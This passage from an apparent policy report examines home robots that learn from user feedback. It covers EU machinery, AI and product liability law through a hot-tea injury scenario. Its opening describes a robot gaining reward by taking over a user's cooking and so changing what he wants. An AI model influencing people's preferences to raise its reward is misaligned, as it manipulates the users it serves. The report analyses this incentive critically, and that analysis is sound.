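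Neither remedy works well when the robot changes what its user wants. Suppose the man who likes cooking gives the robot 1 point for each evening it helps him. If it takes over the cooking instead, he gives it −1 for each of the first five evenings and 2 for each evening after that. Taking over earns less than helping over five evenings (−5 points against 5), but more over 30 (45 against 30). A robot that aims for long-term satisfaction would therefore take over, and if asked for a rating at the end of the month, the man would say he was happy.

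Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that, under weak conditions, rewarding a system for people's satisfaction at each moment gives it an incentive to influence what they want, if it can do so and plans far enough ahead. Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but can create others. The robot could instead follow the man's original wishes, but then it would keep handing him the knife after he had freely decided to give up cooking.

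Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals for such a system. Each either allowed influence that people would probably not want or made the system so cautious that it would often do nothing. A robot could at least ask the man from time to time which tasks he wants to keep doing himself, and show him how much of the cooking it has taken over since he last answered.

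## European law and safety standards for robots that change after sale

Manufacturers have a lot of freedom to decide what a home robot may learn and how users can undo it, but two European laws will restrict that freedom. The Product Liability Directive, which takes effect in December 2026, determines who pays if a robot injures someone. The Machinery Regulation, which takes effect in January 2027, sets safety conditions for selling a robot. The AI Act adds further requirements, most of which start later.

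| Rules | What they cover for a home robot | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for injuries and damage | 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Safety of the design, including learned behaviour | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act: listed high-risk uses | Emotion recognition, for example | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in products | AI that affects safety | 2 August 2028 |

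### Which home robots count as machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, covers most powered devices with moving parts, but it excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use" that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so the exclusion depends on whether the robot is a household appliance, a term the regulation does not define.

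A robot vacuum cleaner almost certainly qualifies for the domestic-use exclusion. A humanoid such as NEO is harder to classify. It is meant for household chores, which favours the exclusion, but it is strong enough to hurt someone in ways that a dishwasher cannot. A company that also sold the robot to hotels would have a weaker case for the exclusion, because the robot would no longer be only for domestic use.

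A robot excluded from the Machinery Regulation would still have to meet the safety rules for radio equipment and the EU's general rules for consumer products. The general rules require companies to consider a product's learning functions where relevant, but they are much less specific than the Machinery Regulation.

### What the regulation requires of a machine that learns

Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess its risks, including foreseeable hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's "self-evolving behaviour or logic". A company whose robot learns from praise therefore has to consider in advance what the robot might learn. The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Retraining a neural network on users' feedback would surely count, but it is less clear whether adding a line to a robot's written memory would.

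The control system of a self-evolving machine must not make it act "beyond its defined task and movement space". This strictly limits a robot that only folds laundry at a table, but it restricts a humanoid much less if the manufacturer can define the task as "household chores" and the space as the whole home. A narrower definition would protect people better, but it could also stop owners from teaching the robot new tasks.

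It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The regulation does not specify who must be able to do this. A manufacturer might argue that its own engineers are enough, but a family with a misbehaving robot would want to restore an earlier version themselves.

The rule closest to a hard constraint applies to all control systems. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and the design must prevent the machine or an operator from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. This explicitly includes changes during a learning phase. Operators include anyone who operates or adjusts the machine, so a user who gives feedback would probably count. FEAST's fixed ranges for speed and distance fit this rule well, but a home robot that let its user teach it to carry a knife closer to people, as Baxter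 did, would not.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data from accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, and its control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. These provisions clearly cover hackers, but they may not cover an abusive partner who gives the robot false feedback, because the partner is an authorised user and the robot may store preferences separately from its safety-critical data.

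Systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function need a special conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet the requirements. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep machine learning out of those functions. For example, a robot could use a neural network to learn how its owner likes the table set, and a fixed filter to limit its speed near people.

### The AI Act's smaller role

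The AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems were originally going to apply directly to machinery. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect of these requirements will depend on what the Commission writes.

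The same law clarifies that an AI system used only for convenience does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that learns which shelf the mugs go on would therefore not count, but one that learns how fast to carry a full kettle might.

If a home robot falls outside the Machinery Regulation, the AI Act's high-risk requirements could still apply to it directly from 2 August 2028, through the rules for radio equipment. They would apply only if the robot needed an outside safety assessment, and an assessment needed solely because of radio interference does not count. Many home robots would probably fall outside the requirements for this reason.

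Emotion recognition is on a separate list of high-risk uses, and the requirements for those uses start on 2 December 2027. A robot that watched its users' faces to judge whether they liked its actions could fall into this category, even if it posed no physical danger.

### A safety standard still in revision

Laws like these set general duties, which technical standards turn into specific, testable requirements. The main standard for home robots is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization. Its 2014 edition covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, devices that physically assist a person, and robots that carry people.

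The final draft of ISO's revised standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still awaiting approval in June 2026. It covers personal and commercial robots but excludes industrial and medical ones, so a feeding robot sold as a medical device would need to meet other standards. ISO's summary of the draft mentions physical contact with people and functional safety (whether safety systems work reliably), but not learning.

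According to EUROGIP, there were no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation as of August 2026. Manufacturers can follow harmonised standards to show that they comply with the law. Without them, a manufacturer has to work out for itself how to show that a robot's learning phase is safe.

### Liability for what a robot learns later

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*) entitles people to compensation when a defective product injures them or damages their property or personal data. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. After a correction in May 2026, the directive applies to products that companies first supply in the EU after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules still cover earlier products.

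Software counts as a product, so a company like Physical Intelligence, which supplies models for other firms' robots, could be liable alongside the robot's manufacturer if its model were defective.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people can reasonably expect or than the law requires, even if the manual warns of the danger. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's recitals, introductory paragraphs that guide courts but create no duties by themselves, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm."

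A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software within its control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control if it can still supply updates, even if it has not sent any. The recitals specifically include machine-learning algorithms, so a company that can still update a robot would find it hard to use this defence when the defect comes from what the robot has learned.

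The directive does not cover every harm in this report's earlier examples. The older man whose robot gradually took over the cooking could not claim for losing the habit. A person frightened by a robot at night could claim for psychological harm only if it was medically recognised. A breach of privacy alone is not grounds for a claim, although other laws may provide a remedy.

Under the Product Liability Directive, claims usually expire ten years after the product first went on sale, but a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. According to the directive's recitals, continuous learning can amount to such a modification. But under the Machinery Regulation, a modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, among other conditions. Manufacturers plan for ordinary personalisation, so it probably would not restart the ten-year period.

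EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and at least one is running late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's consultation on a draft law ended on 12 November, but the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. An EU directive generally cannot impose duties on a private company until a country has adopted a national law. Someone injured by a new robot in Austria might therefore have to rely on the older rules for a while.

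The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October over whether to bring such rules back.

### Hot tea and a guest

Suppose that in February 2027 a couple buys a robot covered by the Machinery Regulation, in a country that has implemented the directive. At first the robot carries tea at 0.5 metres per second. One owner praises it whenever the tea arrives quickly, and by June it carries full cups at 1 metre per second. A guest steps into the hallway, the robot brakes, and the tea burns the guest's arm.

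The guest can claim against the manufacturer even though they didn't buy the robot. They have to prove the injury, the defect and the link between the two, but the directive makes this easier. If they show that the robot broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court presumes that it was defective. The most suitable requirement is the rule against changes to settings that could create a hazard. If burns are a typical result of such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the burn. The manufacturer can try to rebut both presumptions.

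The company might argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory. This argument will probably fail if the company can still update the robot. Even if it cannot, the guest could reply that the robot was defective from the start because it was always able to learn an unsafe speed.

If the robot was defective, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the guest by blaming the owner who praised the robot. National law might still let the manufacturer recover some of the money from the owner, or let the guest sue the owner for carelessness.

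The answer could be different if the tea had burned the owner who praised the robot, because a court may reduce compensation when the injured person is partly at fault. The court would have to decide whether praising a fast delivery counts as fault, given that most people would not expect a "thank you" to change how a robot takes a corner.

A third defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the robot. This defence would be hard to maintain because Mehta and Losey warned in 2022 that a robot might not learn safe behaviour from people unless its designers set limits. Countries can also restrict the defence for some products.

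Evidence may be a bigger problem for the guest. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. But the records that the Machinery Regulation requires may not show what the owner taught the robot. A self-evolving machine must record how its software-based safety systems make decisions, but those records might not include the owner's praise. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, which would help more if a learned speed counts as such a change. The manufacturer must keep the decision records for only one year, so those from June 2027 could be gone by July 2028, although the guest has at least until June 2030 to sue. A separate log, of interventions and new versions of safety software, must cover five years. The regulation reserves both the decision records and this log for showing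 authorities that the machine complies, so a court would have to decide whether the guest could use them too.

The texts also set no maximum speed for carrying a hot drink, so the court would have to judge what level of safety the public can expect, regardless of the speed the robot's owner preferred. The manufacturer could argue that a person carrying tea might have spilled it in the same situation. The guest could reply that a person would have slowed down at the doorway, and that the robot also did so before its owner taught it to move faster.

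Even if the owner had praised the robot to hurt the guest, the manufacturer would still be liable if the robot was defective. The recitals give the example of an attacker who exploits a security weakness. However, whether a robot is defective because it treats false praise as genuine would be a new question for a court.

In the United States, the guest's claim would depend mostly on state law. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency responsible for household products, generally does not approve them before sale.
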